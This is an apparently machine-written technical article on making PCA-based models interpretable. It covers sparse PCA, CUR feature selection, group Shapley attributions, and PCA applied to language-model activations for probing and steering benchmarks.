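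Simple thresholding can also pick the wrong features. In one simulation, three hidden factors generated ten variables, and the third factor was largely a copy of the second. Thresholding the first component kept two variables from the third factor because their loadings were slightly higher (0.401 against 0.395), and dropped two from the more important second factor. Sparse PCA chose the correct four variables. But on a dataset of 16,063 genes, thresholding did slightly better than sparse PCA at the same number of genes. Using 2.5% of the genes, sparse PCA built a first component that explained 40% of the variance, compared with 46% for the ordinary first component.

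Choosing the penalties takes some trial and error. With the method in *Projection Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Merola, 2016), the analyst sets a minimum share of variance instead. The method regresses each full component on a subset of the features and uses the fitted values as the sparse component. If the subset predicts the component with an R² of 0.95, the sparse version explains at least 95% of the variance that the full one does. In the earlier example with three features, the pair x1 and x3 would pass this test, but the pair x1 and x2 would not.

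The formulas for gradients and Integrated Gradients still apply to a classifier trained on sparse components, with the sparse weights in place of W. The contribution table has an entry only where a loading is non-zero, so for the pit props it would have at most 18 entries instead of 78. The classifier may be less accurate, as it was in all four comparisons on medical spectra.

Varimax is a milder option that rotates the retained components to maximise the variance of the squared loadings within each one. In the running example, every squared loading is 0.5, so the variance is zero. A 45-degree rotation changes the squared loadings to 1 and 0, which maximises their variance and recovers x1 and x2.

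Rotation preserves the total variance of the retained components, but the loadings rarely become exactly zero. If PCA kept only z1, there would be no other component to rotate it with, so z1 would remain an equal mixture of x1 and x2.

### Selecting original features

Feature selection keeps some of the measured features and discards the rest. The CUR decomposition, which Michael Mahoney and Petros Drineas promoted for data analysis in 2009, does this without using labels. It approximates a data table by the product of three matrices CUR, where C contains actual columns of the table (features), R contains actual rows (cases), and U is a small matrix that links them.

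To choose the columns, CUR gives each feature a leverage score, the average of its squared loadings in the first r components:

ℓ_j = (W_j1² + … + W_jr²)/r

It then draws columns at random, favouring those with high scores. With enough columns and rows, the reconstruction error is very likely to be at most slightly more than twice that of PCA with r components.

The scores depend heavily on r, the number of components used. In the three-feature example, where x2 nearly repeats x1, the scores for one component are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23, so choosing the two highest-scoring features would give two near-duplicates. With two components, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so x3 ranks first. With all three components, every feature has the same score, so the scores can't rank them.

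*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) uses a related score, based on the loadings of the leading components, to choose among 84 features for monitoring cutting tools. To preserve each input's physical meaning, it selects features instead of projecting them.

Leverage scores can miss features that matter for the label. In the Cardiff Airport data, the best predictor of cloud height was the component with the least variance, approximately air temperature minus dewpoint. Leverage scores from the other two components would favour sea temperature, followed by either air temperature or dewpoint. A model with only one of air temperature and dewpoint could not compute their difference.

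*rCUR*, which presents a software package for the method, reports that a few percent of the gene probes classified the samples in a large, mixed collection as well as the full set did.

Selecting features can also reduce the number of measurements needed. PCA can't do this, because computing even one dense component requires every feature. *Reducing acquisition time and radiation damage* applies CUR to spectro-microscopy, which records a spectrum at each point of an image. The method selects which energy levels and which rows of the image to measure, then estimates the rest from those measurements.

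Supervised selection uses the labels, for example by ranking features by their mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The usual ranking scores features one at a time, so it avoids the cloud-height problem only if the features are also informative on their own.

Any selection method can drop a feature that matters as much as the one it keeps. Suppose the label is x1 + x2 and a method keeps only x1. The best linear model is then 1.6·x1, which predicts 4.8 for the case (3, 1) and attributes all of it to x1. That attribution is exact for the model, but x2 has the same weight in the label as x1. The choice between them was arbitrary, and the method might have kept x2 with another sample.

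### Comparisons on the same data

Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, compared PCA with feature selection on 400 patient records with 24 fields each. They tried nine classifiers on each version of the data and refitted every preprocessing step within each training fold, so that no information leaked from the test cases. The best pipelines that used all records were:

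| Inputs | Cross-validated accuracy | Correct on 120 held-out records |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, 27 components | 99.4% | 119 |
| All 24 fields | 99.1% | 117 |
| Eight selected fields | 98.7% | 118 |

These differences are smaller than the variation between folds. When Yang and Zhao repeated the whole pipeline selection inside each fold, PCA reached 98.7% and the original fields reached 98.5%. The choice of classifier mattered more, since PCA raised XGBoost's accuracy by about 1.6 points in the main analysis but lowered logistic regression's.

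PCA also didn't make the inputs simpler in this case. Several fields are categorical and take up one column per level, so the 24 fields became 47 columns. Standardising gave every column the same variance, so a field with many columns had more influence on the components than a numeric field, which has only one. The 27 components require all 24 fields, whereas the selected model requires eight tests or facts about the patient.

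The selected list was fairly stable. Across 60 training folds, the method always chose serum creatinine, haemoglobin, packed cell volume and red blood cell count. It chose sodium in only 53% to 77% of the folds that used all records. The method always kept haemoglobin, packed cell volume and red blood cell count even though they are closely related measures of red blood cells, which illustrates that ranking features separately doesn't remove duplicates.

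Diabetes had the third-largest SHAP importance in the model with all 24 fields, but it was not among the final eight, so it cannot appear in an explanation of the smaller model. Accuracy is not a reason to prefer either model's explanation, because several sets of fields predict the label almost equally well. For instance, removing creatinine and blood urea together changed the full model's accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

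Yang and Zhao computed no attributions for the PCA model, so their study compares how easily people can name the inputs, not how faithful the explanations are. The dataset is also unusually easy, since classifiers given only which values were missing already had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 to 0.88. On a harder problem, either method could reduce performance more.

*Multimodal AI predicts clinical outcomes of drug combinations from preclinical data* (2025) made a similar comparison with 20,684 genes, to predict how human tumours grown in mice would respond to drugs. It compared PCA with 25, 60 and 100 components against selections of 25 and 100 genes. PCA with 60 and 100 components kept 79.9% and 90.2% of the variance, but did marginally worse than PCA with 25 components, which kept 64.5%. The paper concludes that its results are robust to the choice of method, which suggests that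 25 named genes could replace 25 components that each mix thousands of genes. But removing gene expression entirely had little effect on predictions of response, and a clearer effect on predictions of how long a tumour would go without progressing. The response predictions are therefore weak evidence about any of the methods.

In their recipe study, Fossemò and colleagues measured both accuracy and the quality of explanations. Besides rules that imitated a neural network, they used ILASP to learn rules directly from people's choices between recipes. To check the rules against people's stated tastes, the researchers kept the features that appeared in each set of rules, replaced their weights with the person's own survey ratings, and compared the resulting choices. The table compares rules on features selected by their loadings in eight components with rules on ten components themselves:

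| Rules learned from | Agreement with target | Precision against stated tastes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, selected features | 65.8% | 54.7% | 1.9 hours |
| Network, components | 69.3% | 28.5% | 25 seconds |
| People's choices, selected features | 77.5% | 42.7% | 43 hours |
| People's choices, components | 71.8% | 29.3% | 25 seconds |

Selected features matched both people's real choices and their stated tastes better than components did. Components imitated the network better with 190 training pairs, but with 105, agreement was 72.4% for components and 73.7% for selected features.

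The low precision for components may be partly due to retro-projection, which replaces each component with a few of its features. The study also covers only the ten people whose networks were most accurate.

### Training on features and explaining along components

An analyst can also reverse the usual order by training the model on the original features and using components only to explain it. Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, proposes this for models with many correlated inputs. If h is the trained model and T is the PCA transformation, the function to explain is

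h(T⁻¹(z)) = h(Wz + mean)

Software can treat this function as if it were a model trained on components. For example, to plot the effect of the first component, the analyst sets z1 to a chosen value in every case, leaves the other components unchanged, converts each case back to the original features, runs h and averages the results. This average is called partial dependence. The same approach works with permutation importance and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which add up the model's responses to small changes.

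The transformation must be invertible here because the model needs a value for every original feature, and z1 alone doesn't determine them. The composed model doesn't have this requirement because it only converts features into components. Suppose h has learned (x1² − x2²)/2. Setting the missing z2 to zero would always give x1 = x2, so h would be 0 in every case and the features would appear to have no effect. The analyst therefore has to keep all the components for the calculation, even when plotting only a few.

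Brenning tested the method on 1,000 locations in the Andes of central Chile, using a random forest to recognise rock glaciers, which are slow-moving masses of rock and ice with ridges and furrows on their surfaces. Half of the locations had rock glaciers. Six of the 46 features described the terrain, such as its slope. The other 40 measured striped textures in satellite images, and most of these features had a correlation above 0.9 with at least one other.

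The forest's accuracy was 0.801 on the original features and 0.791 on components, a difference of about ten locations. Brenning reports that PCA can reduce accuracy more in other applications. Another reason to explain a model after training is that an auditor often can't change its inputs.

The 46 separate ALE plots were hard to summarise. Brenning then ran PCA on the texture features alone, which keeps the components from mixing texture with terrain. The first two texture components held 72.2% of the variance in those features, and each had a recognisable meaning:

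- The first was roughly the average of all texture features, so it measured how striped the surface was overall. Higher values raised the predicted probability of a rock glacier.
- The second was high where stripes did not form a coherent, repeated pattern. High values generally lowered the probability, and Brenning suggests that such places may be erosion gullies or jagged slopes.

Slope was the most important feature overall. When Brenning shuffled one texture feature at a time, each seemed unimportant because its near-duplicates still carried the same information. When he shuffled the first two texture components instead, both ranked high. Texture as a whole did matter, since accuracy fell to 0.759 without it, compared with 0.696 without the terrain features.

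Running PCA separately on groups of features reduces dimensions less effectively when the groups are correlated, because each component can combine features from only one group. In the running example, if x1 and x2 belonged to different groups, there would be no reduction. The effect was probably small here, as no texture feature had a correlation above 0.32 with a terrain feature.

Plots of one component at a time can also hide effects. A model that outputs (x1² − x2²)/2 is z1·z2 in terms of components. Averaging over either component gives a flat line for the other, although the model depends strongly on both. Plots for x1 and x2 would show the curves correctly. Brenning's two-dimensional plots, which vary a pair of components together, would reveal this interaction, but 46 components give 1,035 pairs to check.

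If the components are hard to interpret, Brenning offers a version that keeps one original feature and removes its linear effect from the others. In the running example, keeping x1 makes the second input x2 − 0.6·x1. If x1 changes while that input stays fixed, x2 changes as the correlation would suggest. For the case (3, 1), setting x1 to 0 then changes x2 from 1 to −0.8 and lowers the score by 4.32, compared with 4.5 if x2 stays at 1. The result is still attributed to a measured feature, but it describes a typical change in the data rather than a change in that feature alone.

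### Attributions to groups of features

Analysts can also simplify the explanation by computing one attribution for each group of related features, without changing the model or its inputs. As with bands of wavelengths, they can add up the individual Shapley values within each group, or compute a group Shapley value by switching all of the group's features on together.

*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) argues for the group version. Suppose a lender records late payments in two columns, one for those up to three months late and one for those more than three months late. It could instead record all late payments in one column and those more than three months late in the other. Both pairs of columns contain the same information, so the attribution to "late payments" should be the same.

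In one version of the paper's example, an applicant has 0 late payments in the first column and 40 in the second, and an unrelated third feature is high enough to produce a score near 1 on its own. The individual Shapley values for late payments add up to ½. In the other version, both payment columns contain 40, and either one is enough to raise the score to 1. Their values add up to ⅔ because three inputs are each sufficient, instead of two. The group Shapley value is ½ in both versions.

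Chen, Chen and Ye prove that group Shapley values never change under an invertible transformation within a group. Sums of Integrated Gradients also stay the same if the transformation is linear, but may change if it involves ratios such as debt divided by income. The totals in the kidney study may also depend on the encoding, because Yang and Zhao added up SHAP values over the columns that encoded each category. Switching those columns together would have made the totals independent of the encoding.

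Another objection in the paper is that sums can move in the wrong direction. In one example, an applicant gets more late payments, which can only raise the model's risk score, yet the summed Shapley values for late payments fall from 1.33 to 1.17, while the group value stays at 1. The sum falls because a third feature, which was reducing the risk, can no longer offset the late payments as often, and its attribution moves from −0.33 to −0.17. The sum describes the model correctly, but an applicant would find it very confusing.

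Group Shapley values work particularly well with a separate PCA for each group. Suppose a lender runs one PCA on payment history and another on income. Switching on all the payment components has the same effect on the classifier as switching on all the payment features, because those components depend only on the payment features. The group Shapley values for the classifier f and the composed model g are therefore equal, even if each PCA drops some components.

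A publisher of confidential data, such as ULB, could run PCA within named groups of features and say which components belong to which group. Readers could then compute exact attributions for groups such as "merchant" or "location" without having the projection matrix or learning the individual features. The protection would be weaker in one respect, because each component would combine fewer features and so have fewer loadings for an attacker to work out.

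A group total can hide opposing effects. In the running example, a single group containing both features would get 4, which doesn't show that x2 lowers the score. The Owen value splits a group's total among its features by averaging each feature's contribution over orders in which features of the same group are switched on consecutively. With only one group, this gives the ordinary Shapley values of 4.5 and −0.5.

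### Choosing a method for the purpose

For a decision about one person, the most direct option is to train the classifier on a modest number of named features. The kidney comparison suggests that this may reduce accuracy very little, though a lender should check on its own data. If a PCA model is already in use, attributions for the composed model can supply the reasons. A group such as "payment history" may be too broad for a notice that must give specific reasons, so the lender would also need Owen values to identify the features within it. The lender could not use a simpler model just to explain the decision, because the reasons have to come from the model that made it.

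A scientist usually wants to know which measurements relate to the outcome, and arbitrary choices in feature selection do more harm for that purpose. A paper that names one gene may leave readers thinking that the genes correlated with it don't matter. Calculating attributions for groups of features, or running a separate PCA on each group, keeps correlated features together. If a short list is necessary, the paper should report how often each feature was selected across resampled data and which discarded features could have replaced it. Sparse PCA is useful for finding groups that nobody has defined in advance, but its components need the same checks. They also describe how the features vary together, which may have little to do with the outcome.

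Debugging requires keeping the model as it is, because retraining on sparse components or selected features would produce a different model that might not have the fault. An engineer can first check the contribution table to see which sensor drives an unexpected score and through which component. If the model was trained on hundreds of correlated original features, Brenning's plots can show whether it responds sensibly to broad patterns such as overall texture. The engineer should then change only the suspected sensor's reading and rerun the model, since a component plot shows the effect of changing many readings at once and can't isolate a fault in one of them.

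## PCA on the internal activations of neural networks

Researchers also run PCA inside neural networks, where the original features are numbers that the network computes. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Each entry in the list is a neuron. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, for example to tell whether a question is rhetorical. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is an autoencoder feature, and researchers name it after the inputs that activate it.

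In 1991, Elman used PCA to trace the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Today researchers often use PCA only as a step before applying a probe.

### A linear probe on components is one direction

A linear probe with weights v on the PCA components of an activation is equivalent to a linear probe with weights Wv on the full activation, where the columns of W are the principal directions. The same is true of any linear classifier trained on components. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) derives this conversion because it trains probes on two datasets, each with its own PCA, so the probes' weights can be compared only after they are converted to the full activation space.

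For most purposes, PCA costs the explanation nothing here. The explanation of a linear probe is its direction, and hardly anyone wants to read thousands of neuron weights one by one. People more often ask which tokens raised the score. Since the activation depends on the tokens, the chain rule continues back to them:

gradient for token t = J_tᵀ W v

where J_t holds the derivatives of the activation with respect to the numbers that represent token t. PCA enters only through Wv, so two probes with the same Wv give the same token gradients, even if only one of them was trained on components. A nonlinear probe has no single direction, but W∇f(z) takes the place of Wv for each input.

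Sometimes the original positions in the list do have a meaning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models use written reasoning, joins the activations of three tokens, with 3,584 numbers each, and reduces the resulting 10,752 numbers to 128 components. Each component can mix all three tokens. For a linear probe, though, Wv splits into three blocks of 3,584 weights, and adding up the contributions within each block gives the exact share of each token position.

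### How many components a probe needs

The number of components sometimes matters little. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best probe accuracy varied by at most five percentage points between 4 and 64 components. But *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for tree structures in activations, found a substantial gain between 10 and 50 components, although the first ten held about 90% of the variance in most layers. *H-Probes* still used ten in its main experiments, partly because they gave sharper results when the probe's directions were removed from the model.

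Yao and colleagues kept 64 components. They checked this choice with a difference of means, which uses the average activation of one class minus that of the other as its direction. Keeping only those components changed its AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) by less than one percentage point. They also infer that the later components together hold only a minor fraction of the variance, because the 64th holds well under 1%. This doesn't follow, because thousands of small shares can add up to a large one. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 128 components hold only 52.7% of the variance at one layer.

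The check is also less informative about the trained probes that Yao and colleagues used in the same 64 dimensions. If the class means differ by d_k along component k, which has variance λ_k, a difference of means gives that component the weight d_k, while a linear discriminant gives it d_k/λ_k. For the same d_k, the discriminant gives a component with a hundredth of the variance a hundred times the weight, so truncation could hurt a trained probe while leaving a difference of means almost unchanged.

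Activations often have more dimensions than there are labelled examples, which is a good reason to compress them. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts tested. Many directions can then fit the training data equally well, so perfect accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses.

*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses when compression helps. In its model, PCA learns components from unlabelled data, and a linear regression then uses them on a separate labelled dataset. Keeping as few components as possible works best when there is plenty of unlabelled data but few labels. With little unlabelled data, PCA estimates the components poorly, so keeping more is safer.

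Their error formula also includes "leaked signal", the part of the dropped signal that turns up as weight on the kept components. This can happen when PCA and the probe use different data, because the kept and dropped components may be correlated in the probe's data. In the two-feature example, suppose PCA fitted on other data keeps only x1, and the label is x2. Regression gives x1 a weight of 0.6, so the explanation attributes the label entirely to x1, even though it depends only on x2. If PCA were fitted on the probe's own data, regression would give the kept components zero weight for any label that depended only on dropped components.

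### Inputs that already have names

Applying PCA loses more interpretability when the probe's inputs are features that already have names. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on the activations of a chest X-ray model and had a language model describe some of them. One description was "Oblique course of a chest drain/tube crossing the mid-thorax". A doctor could understand a probe that relied on this feature. The autoencoder also activates only 64 features for each image patch, which keeps the explanation short.

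If PCA runs on those features first, each component can mix thousands of them, so the probe's inputs no longer have names. The projection matrix can map attributions back to the named features. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values correctly give inactive features zero attribution when the baseline is zero, but when the baseline is the average, even inactive features generally get a small attribution, which makes the list of attributed features long again. Training the probe directly on the features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, would keep the names and the list short.

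Single neurons are harder to name because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues describe early work that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length, but a name based on a neuron's strongest examples can be wrong for its other examples.

How much readability PCA removes may also depend on the type of neuron. Transformers pass activations from layer to layer in a shared stream, and the weight matrices around it could largely compensate for a rotation of its axes, so there is no strong reason to expect each axis to have its own meaning. Rotating this stream with PCA may therefore lose little that was readable. Inside a layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives those axes a more definite role, so rotating them may lose more.

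### Whether principal directions match concepts

If principal directions matched concepts, components could be better units of explanation than neurons. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on two sizes of the language model Gemma-2, at two layers each. They took 500 concepts per layer and used another language model to write texts with each concept. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only recognise words.

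In the detection test, each method had to tell which texts contained the concept. In the steering test, the researchers added the method's direction to the activations while the model wrote an answer. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The average results include:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
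|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The PCA method took the first component of activations from texts that contained the concept. This makes the task hard, because subtracting the mean removes what those texts have in common and leaves only their differences. However, running PCA on all the texts did not significantly change the results. The component's arbitrary sign is another difficulty, since reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. Wu and colleagues consider the result impressive for a method that isn't trained to find the concept.

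Using the training labels to choose the feature raised the autoencoder's score to 0.917, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering. Neither result changes the conclusion that PCA's direction of greatest variance is usually a poor guide to a chosen concept. This benchmark didn't test a probe trained on many components, which is a different method.

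Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the activations and used its token attributions to detect concepts. Integrated Gradients scored 0.426 and gradient times input scored 0.246, both worse than guessing. But an attribution divides one text's score among its tokens, and it can do this correctly without being useful for ranking different texts.

*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) used a causal test. It ran a model on two inputs, copied part of the activation from the second run into the first, and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For example, if the copied part encodes the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, the model should now choose the letter at the second question's answer position. It divided activations into neurons, principal components or autoencoder features, and trained a mask to choose which ones to copy. Another method, distributed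 alignment search, learned new directions for each concept.

The table shows how often Gemma-2 gave the predicted output, averaged over layers. ARC and MCQA are sets of multiple-choice questions, and the last column concerns the country a city is in:

| Part copied | ARC, answer | ARC, position | MCQA, answer | MCQA, position | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 88% | 76% | 95% | 77% | 57% |
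| Neurons | 82% | 63% | 84% | 63% | 53% |
| Principal components | 78% | 64% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Autoencoder features | 70% | 54% | 73% | 51% | 49% |
| Whole activation | 63% | 43% | 61% | 44% | 49% |

Principal components clearly beat autoencoder features on ARC, but fell 16 points behind them on the MCQA answer, where they did worse than copying the whole activation. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 MCQA examples were too few to estimate good components. Neurons did better than components in most comparisons, so the original axes are not arbitrary for this purpose. The learned directions did better still, so a rotation can help, but the one that maximises variance is seldom the right one. Even where components did well, the mask could select many of them, so a high score doesn't mean that any single component matches a concept.

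Later methods have moved away from a single linear rotation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved results on this benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models variation within separate regions of activation space, which is closer to running a different PCA in each one. On MCQA, it beat ordinary PCA on Gemma and nearly matched neurons.

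The components also depend on the texts used to compute them. Yao and colleagues ran PCA on the same models' activations for tweets and for Reddit comments, and the average cosine similarity between corresponding components was close to zero. This could be partly because the sign of each component is arbitrary, and similarities of 0.8 and −0.8 average to zero. Still, "component 3" of a model's activations means little unless the reader knows which texts were used.

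### Probes compared with differences of means

In *AxBench*, the linear probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means was more than twice as good at steering. Fel and colleagues explain that the two can diverge because a probe is a filter, while a difference of means is a pattern. A pattern describes how the activation moves when a concept changes, so steering should follow the pattern. A filter also contains weights that only cancel noise.

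They place both on a scale that ends in PCA. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between the score v·h and the concept, and let V be the score's variance. The scale consists of the directions that maximise

R² · V^γ

With γ = 0, only prediction counts, which gives the least-squares probe. With γ = 1, the product is proportional to the squared dot product of v and the difference between the class means, so it is largest when v points along that difference. As γ grows, variance dominates and v approaches the first principal component.

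The suppressor example, with x1 = y + n1 and x2 = n2, shows the trade-off:

| Direction | Weights | R² | Variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | (0.78, −0.62) | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| First component | (0.87, 0.48) | 0.31 | 2.44 | 0.76 |

Suppose a concept y should not affect a model's score. If the model has weights (0.8, 1), its score rises by 1.6 when y goes from −1 to 1, because x1 rises by 2. This happens even though the weights are perpendicular to the probe, which makes the model appear unaffected by y. The score would be unaffected only if the weights were perpendicular to the difference of means, with no weight on x1.

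Fel and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and waterbirds on land and water backgrounds. In their training images, the background always matched the type of bird, so a classifier could classify the birds from the background alone. They trained classifiers on the fixed activations of DINOv2, an image model, and penalised the attribution to a background direction. They found the direction using separate images in which birds and backgrounds were balanced.

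Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was about 90% with a difference of means and about 80% with a logistic probe. The least-squares end of the scale did worst, at 61% to 63%. Accuracy was similar for γ between 1 and 2, then fell as the direction turned towards the first principal component. This experiment used an image model and measured how well each direction worked as a training penalty, so it doesn't show that a difference of means detects concepts better.

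In language models, the choice of method can change which texts appear typical in an explanation. Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of trained probe, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, had nearly the same direction. Each probe's cosine similarity with the difference of means was mostly below 0.7 on the tweets and about 0.5 on the Reddit comments. PCA did not distort these comparisons, since multiplying by W preserves the angle between two probes on the same components. All three methods detected rhetorical questions about equally well on the Reddit data, but the top fifth of questions under a trained probe and under the difference of means had an overlap of only about 0.25, meaning the two lists shared about 40% of their entries.
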